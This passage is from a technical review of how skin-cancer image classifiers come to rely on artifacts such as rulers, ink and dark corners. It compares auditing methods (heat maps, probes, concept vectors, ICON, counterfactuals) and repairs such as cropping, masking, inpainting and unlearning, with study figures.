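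Even a gradient map that highlights the lesion may not show which features the model used. In *Evaluating Machine Learning-based Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2024), most maps highlighted the lesion, but they tended to highlight all of it, so the researchers couldn't tell which features mattered. For one diagnosis, the maps highlighted unrelated areas, including normal skin, although the model recognised that diagnosis fairly well. Donde also found correctly classified melanomas whose maps highlighted areas almost entirely outside the lesion.

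In these cases, either the model was using the background or the map was wrong, and the map alone can't show which. There is good reason to suspect the maps. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) shows that Grad-CAM fails on a network with a built-in mask, even though it passes an earlier sanity check of whether a map depends on the network and its training data. Heat maps can also miss a shortcut. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a false cue that Adebayo and colleagues had planted.

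Some cues, such as a pink tint from the lighting, cover the whole photograph, so a saliency map has no particular region to highlight.

Researchers also tend to inspect heat maps one image at a time and choose the examples themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a statistical test called OSCAR. It divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by their average heat-map value, and takes each region's median rank across the test set. It does this for the audited model, a model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. If the audited model's ranking is similar to the attribute model's, the audited model may be using the attribute.

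The researchers tested OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, but not on skin. It would probably suit dark corners or a scale bar that software always draws in the same place. But ink can lie anywhere around a lesion, so its effect would be spread over many regions. The result also depends on the accuracy of the underlying heat maps.

### Probes and concept vectors

A probe tests whether a layer of a classifier contains information about an artifact, such as a ruler. The researcher runs labelled photographs through the classifier, records the layer's activations (the numbers it produces) and fits a linear model to predict the artifact from them. If the linear model predicts the artifact well, the layer contains information about it. The detectors that Bissoto and colleagues trained on partly covered images don't show even this about a melanoma classifier, because they were separate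 networks trained to find artifacts.

Concept vectors are meant to test whether a model uses an artifact that can be read from its activations. Like the concept ranking of the multimodal model, they measure how a small step along a direction in the activations changes the output. Here the direction separates images with the artifact from images without it. The usual result, called a TCAV score, is the share of images for which the step would raise the melanoma score. A TCAV score of 0.5 means that the direction has no consistent effect.

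The direction that represents a feature inside a classifier can also capture other features that occur with it. Rane and colleagues cite an experiment on photographs of celebrities in which "beard" and "necktie" had nearly the same direction, because both appeared almost only on men. If most inked lesions in the labelled images are melanomas, the direction for ink will point partly towards melanoma, and a step along it will raise the melanoma score even in a classifier that ignores ink.

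The other problem arises in the last layers of some common networks, where the total z is a weighted sum of averaged features. A step along a direction v changes z by w · v for every image, where w is the list of final weights, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1, however small w · v is. Rahman and colleagues ran a standard implementation on skin lesion classifiers, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Such a score shows the direction of an effect but not its size.

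### ICON: dividing up the variation

Rane and colleagues designed their method, ICON, to avoid crediting an artifact with the effect of something that accompanies it. A probe considers one artifact at a time. ICON considers all the labelled artifacts and the diagnosis together, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains:

1. It puts the artifact labels and the diagnoses into one table and the layer's activations into another, and rescales every column to the same spread.
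2. It finds the weighted mix of labels and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. It subtracts that pair from both tables and looks for the next one, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total shared variation.
4. Within each pair, it gives the label with the largest weight all the variation it can explain. The next label gets only what is left over, and so on.
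5. It adds up each label's shares over all the pairs and reports whatever remains as unexplained.

The fourth step is the most important. Suppose a layer's activation follows the diagnosis exactly, and an artifact has a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma. Alone, the artifact seems to explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in activation. ICON starts with the diagnosis, which explains all of the variation and leaves none for the artifact to explain.

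#### The test on skin images

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues needed classifiers whose reliance on an artifact they could control. They took the ISIC 2019 images, removed 795 that already showed a microscope lens, and divided the remaining 24,536 into training, validation and test sets. They then inserted a synthetic microscope lens into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a VGG-16 network on each of the ten versions. The audit covered seven artifacts that occur naturally in the images, plus the synthetic lens and a synthetic timestamp.

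One study measured reliance as the drop in balanced accuracy (the average share of each diagnosis that a network gets right) when the lens was missing from the test images. The drop grew steadily from 0.2 points for the network trained with 10% to 7.0 points for the one trained with 90%.

The two sets of test images differ only in the melanomas, so the whole seven-point drop comes from one diagnosis out of eight or nine. The share of melanomas that the last network recognised must therefore have fallen by roughly 60 points.

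ICON's measure of the lens's influence increased with this reliance. At the networks' output, the lens accounted for about 0% of the variation explained by the labels in the network trained without lenses and 43% in the one trained with the most. Early layers responded to the lens even in the network trained without lenses. That response faded in its later layers, but in the network trained with 40% it persisted to the output.

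The researchers then audited networks for artifacts the networks had never learned, using test images in which the artifact was correlated with something the network did use. In one test, they audited the network trained without lenses on images where the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the other, they audited the 40% network for the timestamp, which appeared in no training images, while the correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95. A correct audit should give a result close to zero in both tests.

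| Method | Lens, in a network trained without it | Timestamp, in a network trained with lenses only |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Probe | Up to 12%, rising with the correlation | Rises with the correlation |
| Concept vector, usual method | Stays high | Swings between 0.5% and 11% |
| Concept vector from average activations | Stays high | About 9% |

When nearly every photograph of a melanoma shows a lens and no other photograph does, a probe that detects melanoma from the classifier's activations will also appear to detect the lens. A hospital that audited its classifier this way, using its own photographs, could wrongly attribute to the classifier an association that exists only in those photographs.

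#### How far to trust ICON

Rane and colleagues assume that a network can't rely on a lens if it never trained on one. This is doubtful, because a network that Pewton and colleagues trained without dark corners still reacted strongly to them. Comparing the scores of Rane and colleagues' network with and without an inserted lens would show whether it relies on the lens.

The rule that prevents false alarms can also hide a real shortcut. Suppose a layer's activation is 0.6 times the diagnosis plus 0.4 times the artifact, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. ICON attributes 94% of the variation to the diagnosis and 6% to the artifact. If the correlation in the audit images were 0.30, ICON would attribute 22% to the artifact for the same network. When the researchers tested whether ICON tracks reliance on the lens, they used only images where that correlation was 0.30. Anyone using ICON should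 therefore choose images in which the artifact is about equally common for every diagnosis.

ICON made errors even in simulated images, where the researchers knew the right answer. On a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong), its error was 0.22 in the layer before the output, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, few enough for a hospital to label by hand.

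ICON can't find an artifact that nobody has labelled. Its output includes the share it leaves unexplained, which in the skin networks was about 80% or more in every hidden layer and 55% at the output of the network trained without lenses. The rest could come from unlabelled cues or from effects that a linear method misses. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with separate tests, as they did for a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. ICON flagged the person's sex as a possible shortcut, and when they retrained the network on data balanced by sex, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to guessing.

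### Asking a second network to change the verdict

A counterfactual image is a photograph altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction. It can reveal cues that nobody thought to label. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues made the most thorough use of counterfactual images on skin classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

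One study trained an image generator for each classifier. The generator learned to alter a photograph so that it still looked real and received a chosen score from the classifier, and to turn the altered version back into roughly the original. The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which was which, compared hundreds of these pairs for each classifier and wrote down every difference they noticed.

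Two of the five classifiers were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were DeepDerm, a reproduction of the 2017 Stanford network trained on the original images; ModelDerm, an academic classifier; and a smaller version of the winning entry from the 2020 ISIC contest.

The commonest difference was the darkness of the lesion, which nearly always counted towards melanoma, as it does for doctors. The background mattered too:

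- Hair usually went with the benign version of dermoscopic images. This fits the weak association between hair and benign lesions in the ISIC images.
- More visible skin grooves went with the benign version for Scanoma and ModelDerm.
- A pinker background counted as benign for some classifiers and malignant for others.

To check the effect of the pink tint, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 of their ISIC images directly, without using the generator. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change from any colour shift was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. A clinic could produce a similar colour shift by changing its lights or its camera's colour settings.

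Most of the other findings haven't been checked by editing a single feature, because nobody can yet change, say, the skin's texture and nothing else. The number of image pairs in which a difference appears also doesn't measure how much that difference affects the score. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the method provides little information about things that are rare in the images, such as patches. They report no effect of rulers on DeepDerm, but this is weak evidence against the Stanford ruler story, because darkening a lesion may be easier for a generator than drawing a ruler.

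*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a more general objection: a change in a generated picture may come from what the generator learned about realistic images rather than from the classifier. If real melanomas tend to have both dark pigment and a blue-white veil, a generator might add both even if the classifier responds only to the pigment. DeGrave and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing their technique so that altered pictures had only to look real. An earlier version encouraged the pictures to resemble real images with the desired verdict.

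Rahman and colleagues tested the objection on classifiers for which they knew the right answer. They trained a diffusion model with a separate control for each of seven dermoscopic features, such as pigmentation, so they could turn one up and measure the effect on a classifier. But the controls also changed other features. Turning up the pigmentation control increased the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2.

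The researchers then trained classifiers to each detect a single feature and checked whether the audit identified it. The first attempt failed because strong veils were so rare (41 of 33,126 images) that the images chosen as having more veil differed from the rest mainly in their blood vessels and pigment network. The "veil" classifier had learned other features, which the audit detected. When the researchers used image pairs matched on the other six features, the audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers, compared with 11 for concept vectors.

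In an audit of 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, which can't have learned anything about melanoma, about 13% of the tests still showed a statistically significant rise. A classifier's response to a change in the picture is therefore meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the response of a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses.

These tests concerned features of the lesion, but the same design would work for artifacts. A network trained to detect rulers, on images where rulers are equally common for every diagnosis, must rely on rulers or something that always comes with them. If an auditing method fails to find rulers in that network, its failure to find them in a melanoma classifier shouldn't reassure anyone.

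### The objection to pasted artifacts

Tests that insert or remove an artifact need no access to the network's internals. Unlike a probe or ICON, they directly measure whether the output changes.

When an artifact is pasted into an image, the network could be responding to the editing rather than the artifact, an objection Sizikova and colleagues raised for hair. Bissoto and colleagues raised a similar concern about tests that cover parts of an image. Painting an area in a solid colour can introduce a pattern the network has never seen, while blurring it may barely affect a network that only separates benign from malignant. A classifier that relies on real ink might also ignore a digital line that doesn't look enough like it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on ink.

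One way to validate pasted artifacts is to compare them with real ones on the same lesions, as the Heidelberg group did with ink. Their results support using their digital ink on the classifier they tested, but another group's software or another classifier would need its own comparison.

Another control is to insert something that also looks pasted on but has no link with a diagnosis. Nauta and colleagues used artificial skin as a control for patches, and Mikołajczyk and colleagues compared rulers with red circles. Without the circles, the small effect of the rulers might have looked like evidence of a shortcut.

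A control insertion has to be neutral, but red may not be. *From What to How* (2025) describes a classifier built on WhyLesion-CLIP, a general image model adapted to skin lesions. Analysis of an internal component suggested that the classifier used red colouring as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to ISIC 2019 images, the share of melanomas classified correctly fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while the share for other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Red is also associated with nevi in the ISIC 2019 labels, which is consistent with this effect. A red circle would therefore be a poor control for a classifier like this one. For rulers, a better control would be a scrambled ruler, with the same black marks in random positions.

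The strongest control is a second network trained on images where the artifact has no link with a diagnosis, as in the test suggested for ink. Both networks are tested on the same pasted images, so if the one trained with the link responds more strongly, the difference must come from what it learned, apart from chance differences between training runs. Training each network several times would show how large those chance differences are. Outside researchers can't use this control on a commercial device, because only the manufacturer can retrain it.

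## Cropping, masking and inpainting

Developers can try to fix a classifier that relies on an artifact by removing the artifact from the photographs. They can crop the picture, black out everything except the lesion, or paint over the artifact with imitation skin. Any of these edits can leave other cues in place, and some add a new one.

### How to test for displacement

Displacement, a shift of reliance to another cue outside the lesion, is easy to miss because researchers usually judge a repair by the model's accuracy on images without the known shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, objects that this can confirm that a model avoids that shortcut but not that it uses the right features instead. Three further tests can help:

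1. Cover the lesion in the edited images, train a new network on what remains, and compare its AUC with the figure from before the edit. An AUC well above 0.50 means that the edited images still contain cues outside the lesion, or that the cover gives something away.
2. Repeat the insertion tests for the other artifacts on the old and the repaired classifier. If rulers change more verdicts after someone has removed the ink, the classifier has moved to rulers.
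3. Score images from a clinic that supplied no training images. This can expose a cue that nobody has thought of, though it doesn't identify the cue.

The hidden-lesion test needs an AUC because accuracy can mislead. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026), several network designs all had an accuracy of about 93.42% on corner crops of HAM10000-derived images, which showed mostly plain skin. The matching figures suggest that each network gave every image the same answer, as probably happened with Trivedi and colleagues' masks.

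### Cropping

Cropping removes dark corners, most rulers and ink on the surrounding skin. It leaves hair, bubbles and ink on the lesion, and it can't remove properties of the whole image, such as a colour tint or the sharpness of a particular camera.

A fixed crop also changes the apparent size of the lesion. If a program keeps the middle 70% of each photograph's width and height and enlarges it to the original size, a nevus 100 pixels wide becomes 143 pixels wide. A classifier that treats large lesions as suspicious may then give the nevus a higher score. Cropping to each lesion's own outline avoids cutting off the border, but it makes a 4 mm mole and a 12 mm melanoma appear the same size.

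Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, compared several crops of the ISIC 2017 challenge images. They trained on 2,150 images and tested on 600, of which 117 showed melanomas. They used lesion outlines (segmentations) drawn by experts and by a network. The table gives the AUC for melanoma.

| Images given to the network | Expert outlines | Automatic outlines |
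|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph (no outline) | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Cropped to the lesion's exact length and width | 0.864 | 0.871 |
| Cropped to 1.4 times the length and width | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Skin blacked out, no crop | 0.825 | 0.790 |
| Skin blacked out, then exact crop | 0.875 | 0.850 |

None of the crops improved the melanoma AUC significantly, though the looser crop came closest (p = 0.09 with expert outlines). Blacking out the skin lowered the AUC significantly, but with expert outlines a tight crop reversed the whole loss, even though the images still showed no surrounding skin. The extra detail in the lesion apparently made up for the information the network had lost from the skin. This makes it more likely that magnification partly explains the Heidelberg cropping result.

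These scores don't show whether cropping reduced reliance on artifacts. The test images came from the same challenge as the training images, so a network could still have improved its score by using rulers or dark corners. The looser crop also keeps a margin on each side a fifth as wide as the lesion, and ink often lies there.

Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, came closer to measuring reliance on shortcuts. They tested networks on PH2, a Portuguese hospital's collection in which most photographs have black corners, then cropped them by hand just enough to remove the corners.

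| Training images | PH2 version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Uncropped | 95.5% | 30.9% |
| HAM10000 | Cropped | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| ISIC 2017 | Uncropped | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| ISIC 2017 | Cropped | 67.5% | 89.4% |

Cropping made both sets of networks more likely to classify lesions as benign, which fits the researchers' suspicion that both had learned to associate black corners with melanoma. It halved the false alarms from the HAM10000 networks but mainly reduced sensitivity in the ISIC networks, perhaps because the corners had been helping them flag melanomas. Cropping also changed the resolution and proportions of the pictures and may have cut into some lesions, so removing the corners may not explain the whole change.

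### Lesion masks

A lesion mask blacks out everything outside the lesion, including diagnostic evidence such as sun damage. It does not remove artifacts that lie on the lesion. It also leaves the lesion's silhouette, which helped Bissoto and colleagues' networks predict the diagnosis.

A classifier could also learn to use errors in the lesion outline. Abhishek, Hamarneh and Kawahara (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, note that poorly defined borders are often strongly associated with malignancy. Lesions with such borders are hard to outline, so badly placed masks may be more common on melanomas.

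To compare masked with whole photographs, Maron and colleagues trained five networks on each version of HAM10000 and of ISIC 2017. A separate network drew the outlines for the masks. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Test images | HAM10000, whole | HAM10000, masked | ISIC 2017, whole | ISIC 2017, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training source | 89.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
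| The other public collection | 58.9% | 61.0% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| PH2 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Two German hospitals | 75.7% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 68.7% |

Masking lowered scores on images from the training source by two or three points. The only large gain was on PH2, for the networks trained on HAM10000. Cropping the black corners by hand raised the unmasked networks from 63.2% to 79.6% there, so most of the benefit of masking on PH2 probably came from removing dark corners.

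Masking made both sets of networks less accurate on images from the German hospitals. The researchers suspect that the automatic outlines were poor on those images. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a badly placed threshold, because the masked ISIC networks had a higher AUC there than the unmasked ones (0.880 against 0.814).

They also replaced the automatic outlines on PH2 with better ones drawn by a dermatologist. The specificity of the ISIC networks fell from 82.4% to 63.2%, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The HAM10000 networks lost 3.7 points of specificity. Only the masks differed, so this works as an insertion test for the style of the outline. The researchers suggest that the automatic masks had a characteristic smoothness or included a typical rim of skin, and that the classifiers had come to depend on this cue, which the masking itself had introduced.

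### Painting over artifacts

Inpainting fills the artifact's area with imitation skin, so the lesion keeps its size and surroundings. The best-known method for hair is DullRazor. *SkinGenBench* (2025), which applied it to both hair and ruler marks, describes these steps:

1. Convert the photograph to grey.
2. Apply a black-hat transform, which picks out dark, hair-like structures against a lighter background.
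3. Turn everything above a set strength into a mask.
4. Fill the masked pixels with texture approximated from the lesion and skin around them.

The lines of a pigment network are dark and narrow, like hairs, so the hair-removal method can erase part of the pattern that doctors use for diagnosis. It can also miss pale hair.

The masks that Wegley and colleagues published for ISIC 2019 would allow the same repair without a detection step, but they combine hair and rulers in a single file. Painting out everything in that file removes both artifacts, so researchers can't tell which removal changed the scores.

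An inpainted image can look perfect and still differ from an untouched one, even outside the filled area. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), a network recognised inpainted photographs with 95.2% accuracy, but this fell to 56.7% when the researchers removed a trace that inpainting leaves across the whole image. Hiding the seam around the filled area would therefore not be enough to make inpainting undetectable. The study used general photographs, but the finding probably matters for skin images because many inpainting programs rebuild the entire picture.

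Inpainting can also change a medical model's predictions. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) describes a test with three inpainted versions of each of 200 children's hand X-rays. The inpainting shifted the grey values, and a model's prediction of the child's sex differed between versions for 29.5% of the children.

Cruder edits leave more obvious artifacts. The training images in *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning* (2026) had flat rectangles covering colour cards, and an image generator trained on them produced flat rectangles in many of its skin images.

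### When the edit marks one diagnosis

Editing is riskiest when one diagnosis needs it more often than the other. Suppose a collection has 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, with rulers on 60 of the melanomas and 10 of the nevi. If a developer paints out every ruler and each filled area is slightly blurred, the blur will appear in the same 60 melanomas and 10 nevi, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut.

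| Rule | Melanomas called malignant | Nevi called benign | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit: malignant if there is a ruler | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 75% |
| After the edit: malignant if there is a blur | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 75% |

The blur is as good a clue as the ruler was, because it appears on the same images. An insertion test with rulers might now find no effect, and the developer might conclude that the problem is solved. At a clinic that doesn't edit its photographs, a classifier that relied only on the blur would label every melanoma benign.

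The remedy is to paint over a ruler-shaped area in the other 130 images too, so that the blur appears in every image and cannot predict the diagnosis. Nauta and colleagues faced this problem in practice because they painted out coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions.

Dark corners are another real case. Pewton and Yap removed them in four steps:

1. They located the edge of the lens's circle and drew a slightly smaller circle inside it, to exclude the shaded rim.
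2. If the corners were medium or large, they cropped away as much black as possible while keeping the picture square.
3. They enlarged the cropped pictures with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible fine detail, and then shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels.
4. They filled the remaining dark area by one of two methods. Telea's method works inwards from the edge and gives each pixel a weighted average of its known neighbours. The Navier–Stokes method uses equations from fluid dynamics to continue lines of equal brightness into the gap.

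In their example, Telea's method left a black line around the old edge, and Navier–Stokes left a visible change of colour. Such traces would appear on the 42% of melanomas and 12% of other lesions that had dark corners.

They trained 18 network designs on 7,848 images and validated them on 1,962, with figures for the best three:

| Network | Corners left in: accuracy, AUC | Telea: accuracy, AUC | Navier–Stokes: accuracy, AUC |
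|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionResNetV2 | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.79, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.88 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.76, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.88 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.86 |

Pewton and Yap call these differences marginal. In their example heat maps, the highlighted area moved from the corners to the lesion, which they considered the main benefit. But the scores would also have stayed similar if the networks had switched from using the corners to using traces left by removing them. Applying the same crop and fill to photographs that never had dark corners would test this.

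### Removing dark corners or training with them

Pewton and colleagues avoided that problem in their later study because only their test images had dark corners. They compared inpainting the corners in the test images with training new networks on copies of the training images, with artificial corners added to images of melanomas and other lesions alike. One set of artificial corners had a hard edge, and a more realistic set had a blurred edge.

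Both remedies helped a little. Across all the test images, the AUC was 0.61 with no remedy, 0.64 or 0.65 with inpainting, and 0.66 with either kind of artificial corner in training. The results for large corners are more informative. The last column gives the average heat-map brightness inside the lens's circle minus the average in the dark area, with brightness measured from 0 to 255.

| Corners in training | Large corners in test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Heat-map difference |
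|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left in | 99% | 1% | 0.58 | −48 |
| None | Navier–Stokes | 81% | 43% | 0.67 | +18 |
| None | Telea | 72% | 50% | 0.68 | +18 |
| Hard-edged | Left in | 96% | 13% | 0.62 | +24 |
| Hard-edged | Navier–Stokes | 73% | 56% | 0.69 | +17 |
| Soft-edged | Left in | 39% | 80% | 0.63 | +9 |
| Soft-edged | Navier–Stokes | 60% | 58% | 0.64 | +20 |

Pewton and colleagues conclude that networks trained with artificial dark corners learned to ignore such corners instead of treating them as melanoma, and they recommend this training over inpainting. Their figures only partly support this. Training with soft-edged corners stopped the network from calling nearly every lesion with large corners malignant, but it then missed 61% of the melanomas with large corners, compared with 15% of those with small corners.

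Painting over the large dark corners raised the soft-edged network's sensitivity from 39% to 60% and lowered its specificity from 80% to 58%. The network seems to have learned to associate large corners with benign lesions, or at least to miss more melanomas when the corners are present. Painting over small corners changed almost nothing, but that was also true of the network trained without corners.

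The heat maps are a poor guide here. The network trained on hard-edged corners had the strongest focus inside the circle in the table, yet it classified 87% of the benign lesions as malignant.

Pewton and colleagues also raised the contrast of some photographs and found faint patterns in the dark corners, radiating from the edge of the lens. They attribute these patterns to light leaking from the dermatoscope's lamps. Natural dark corners may therefore contain details that artificial ones lack, which could partly explain why training with artificial corners worked imperfectly.

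### Rulers in raw, masked and repainted images

In *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) directly compared raw, masked and inpainted training images. They chose ISIC 2018 images so that rulers were strongly linked with melanoma in the source set but not in the target set. Their method leaves the lesion unchanged and uses a diffusion model to repaint everything around it in the style of the target images. They trained on the original and repainted images together.

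| Training images | Accuracy on source images | Accuracy on target images |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.930 | 0.146 |
| Masked, lesion only | 0.671 | 0.385 |
| Raw plus repainted | 0.746 | 0.344 |
| Larger set with artifact labels, for reference | 0.628 | 0.742 |

An accuracy of 0.146 is far below the 0.50 expected from chance, so the network trained on raw images was using the rulers to predict the wrong class. Both repairs lowered accuracy on source images and raised it on target images, which is good evidence that they reduced reliance on rulers. But neither raised target accuracy to 0.50, so even the network trained on masked images still relied on a misleading feature, possibly ruler marks crossing the lesion or another trait that came with the rulers.

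The reason is easier to find for the repainted images. Jin and colleagues kept the originals in the training set, which preserved much of the shortcut. The diffusion model added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones. If every malignant original had a ruler, no benign one did, and each had one repainted copy, rulers would appear on 77% of the malignant training images and 20% of the benign ones, which is still a strong association.

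### Where displacement has been measured

The clearest measured cases of displacement on skin images are shifts to traces of the edits themselves. The networks that Maron and colleagues used on masked images depended on the style of the outline. The classifier that Nauta and colleagues retrained on inpainted images seems to have relied partly on the artificial skin. Displacement to another artifact after cropping, hair removal or dark-corner removal remains a supposition. Nobody appears to have repeated the hidden-lesion test and the insertion tests for the other artifacts after any of these edits.

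Outside dermatology, *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out when removing one shortcut makes another more harmful. In its simplified model, each cue has a fixed strength. The classifier adds the strengths of the cues that point to the correct diagnosis, subtracts those that point the other way, and is correct if the total is above zero. For example, the lesion might have strength 2, a ruler 3 and ink 2, with the absence of a ruler or ink counting as equally strong evidence against melanoma.

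| Melanoma photographed with | Before the repair | After removing ink as a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ink and ruler | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Ink, no ruler | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Ruler, no ink | 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Neither | 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Before the ink cue was removed, the classifier called an inked melanoma malignant with or without a ruler. Now the result depends on whether a ruler is present, although the ruler cue's strength hasn't changed. Removing a cue never reduces the lowest total, and here it raises it from −3 to −1, but the classifier now misses some melanomas that it used to catch.

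The model assumes that the cues occur independently within each diagnosis. If the same nurse adds ink and a ruler to the same lesions, either cue can substitute for the other, and a retrained network may also give the ruler more weight.

Alavi confirmed the effect on photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark were correlated with the type of bird. Editing the images to make the background uninformative lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, though accuracy on the worst combination of cues rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. When both cues were treated, worst-case accuracy reached 98.2%. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, treating only four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

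Faulty edits reduced accuracy more when some shortcuts remained. Alavi corrected only the background shortcut and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the wrong type while keeping the old label. Accuracy on the worst combination fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The closest equivalent for skin images would be hair removal that erases the pigment network from a melanoma, leaving an image labelled "melanoma" without the evidence for that label.

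## Training models to ignore labelled artifacts

Editing photographs leaves traces that a classifier can use. Developers can instead leave the ink and rulers in the pictures and change the training to reduce the network's reliance on them. Most of these methods require someone to label which photographs contain an artifact or where it is in the image.

| Method | What somebody or some program must supply | When it acts |
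|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | A yes-or-no label for the artifact on each training image | During training |
| Penalty on explanations | The artifact's outline on each training image | During training |
| Training for the worst group | Yes-or-no labels for every artifact on each training image | During training |
| Test-time feature selection | A few marked points on each new photograph | At diagnosis |
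| Background swapping | The lesion's outline on each training image | Before training |

### How unlearning works

Unlearning aims to produce internal features that no longer show whether an artifact is present. The network has three parts:

1. A feature extractor, f, turns a photograph into a list of numbers.
2. A diagnosis head, g, calculates the malignancy score from those numbers.
3. An artifact head, h, uses the same numbers to guess whether the photograph contains, say, ink.

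Training improves the artifact head's guesses and at the same time changes the extractor so that those guesses get worse. One widely used version is Learning Not to Learn, which Kim and colleagues published in 2019. In simplified notation, its objective in *Skin Deep Unlearning* is

min over f and g, max over h, of D + λR − μA

- D is the diagnosis head's error, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis.
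- A is the artifact head's error, calculated in the same way from the ink labels.
- R is the average of q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q is the artifact head's probability that there is ink. It is lowest when q is 0.5, so making it small pushes the extractor towards features that leave the artifact head undecided.
- λ and μ are positive numbers that set how much R and A count.

A is subtracted from the total, so the extractor lowers the total by increasing the artifact head's error, and the artifact head raises the total by reducing that error.

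A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the artifact head lets both learn in the same step. Suppose an inked photograph has a feature r = 1 and the artifact head calculates the probability of ink as q = 1/(1 + e⁻²ʳ), which is 0.88. The gradient of the head's error with respect to r is −0.24, so ordinary training would increase r. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient by a negative number, such as −0.3, before it reaches the extractor, so training reduces r instead and the feature becomes a weaker sign of ink.

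Reversal alone has a weakness. It rewards features that make the artifact head confidently wrong, but a head that is always wrong about ink reveals as much as one that is always right. A second method, Turning a Blind Eye, replaces reversal with a confusion loss:

C = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

The confusion loss C is 0.69 when the artifact head's predicted probability of an artifact, q, is 0.5. It rises to 2.31 when q is 0.99 or 0.01, so it penalises certainty in both directions. Training alternates between improving the artifact head and adjusting the rest of the network to reduce D + αC, where D is the diagnosis loss and α sets the weight of the confusion loss.

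Neither method can fully hide an artifact that is associated with the diagnosis. In the invented training set of ten images, ink appeared on four of the five melanomas and one of the five nevi. Even if a network did not use the ink and diagnosed every lesion correctly, the artifact head could still predict the ink correctly on eight of the ten images from the diagnosis alone. To reduce that to five, the number expected by chance, the extractor would have to discard information about the lesion. A weight on unlearning that is too small therefore leaves the shortcut in place, while one that is too large makes the diagnosis less accurate.

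### Seven artifact heads on a trap set

Using artifacts raises a network's score on an ordinary test set, so successfully training it to ignore them can lower the score. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues addressed this by building trap sets, in which artifacts predict opposite diagnoses in the training and test images. For example, if rulers appear beside 70% of melanomas and 30% of benign lesions in the training images, and the reverse is true in the test images, a network that uses only rulers has an AUC of 0.70 on the training images and 0.30 on the test images.

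Their 2022 paper added a setting for how strongly the split is biased, from 0 (random) to 1. At the strongest setting, these are the correlations with melanoma in Bissoto and colleagues' ISIC 2019 images:

| Artifact | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.360 | −0.438 |
| Rulers | 0.352 | −0.335 |
| Gel borders | 0.178 | −0.350 |
| Ink | 0.096 | −0.113 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.056 | 0.049 |
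| Patches | −0.062 | −0.319 |
| Hair | −0.282 | 0.296 |

The trap doesn't work for every artifact. Patches are associated with benign lesions in both the training and test sets, and more strongly in the test set, so relying on them would improve a network's test performance. The association between gel bubbles and diagnosis doesn't reverse either.

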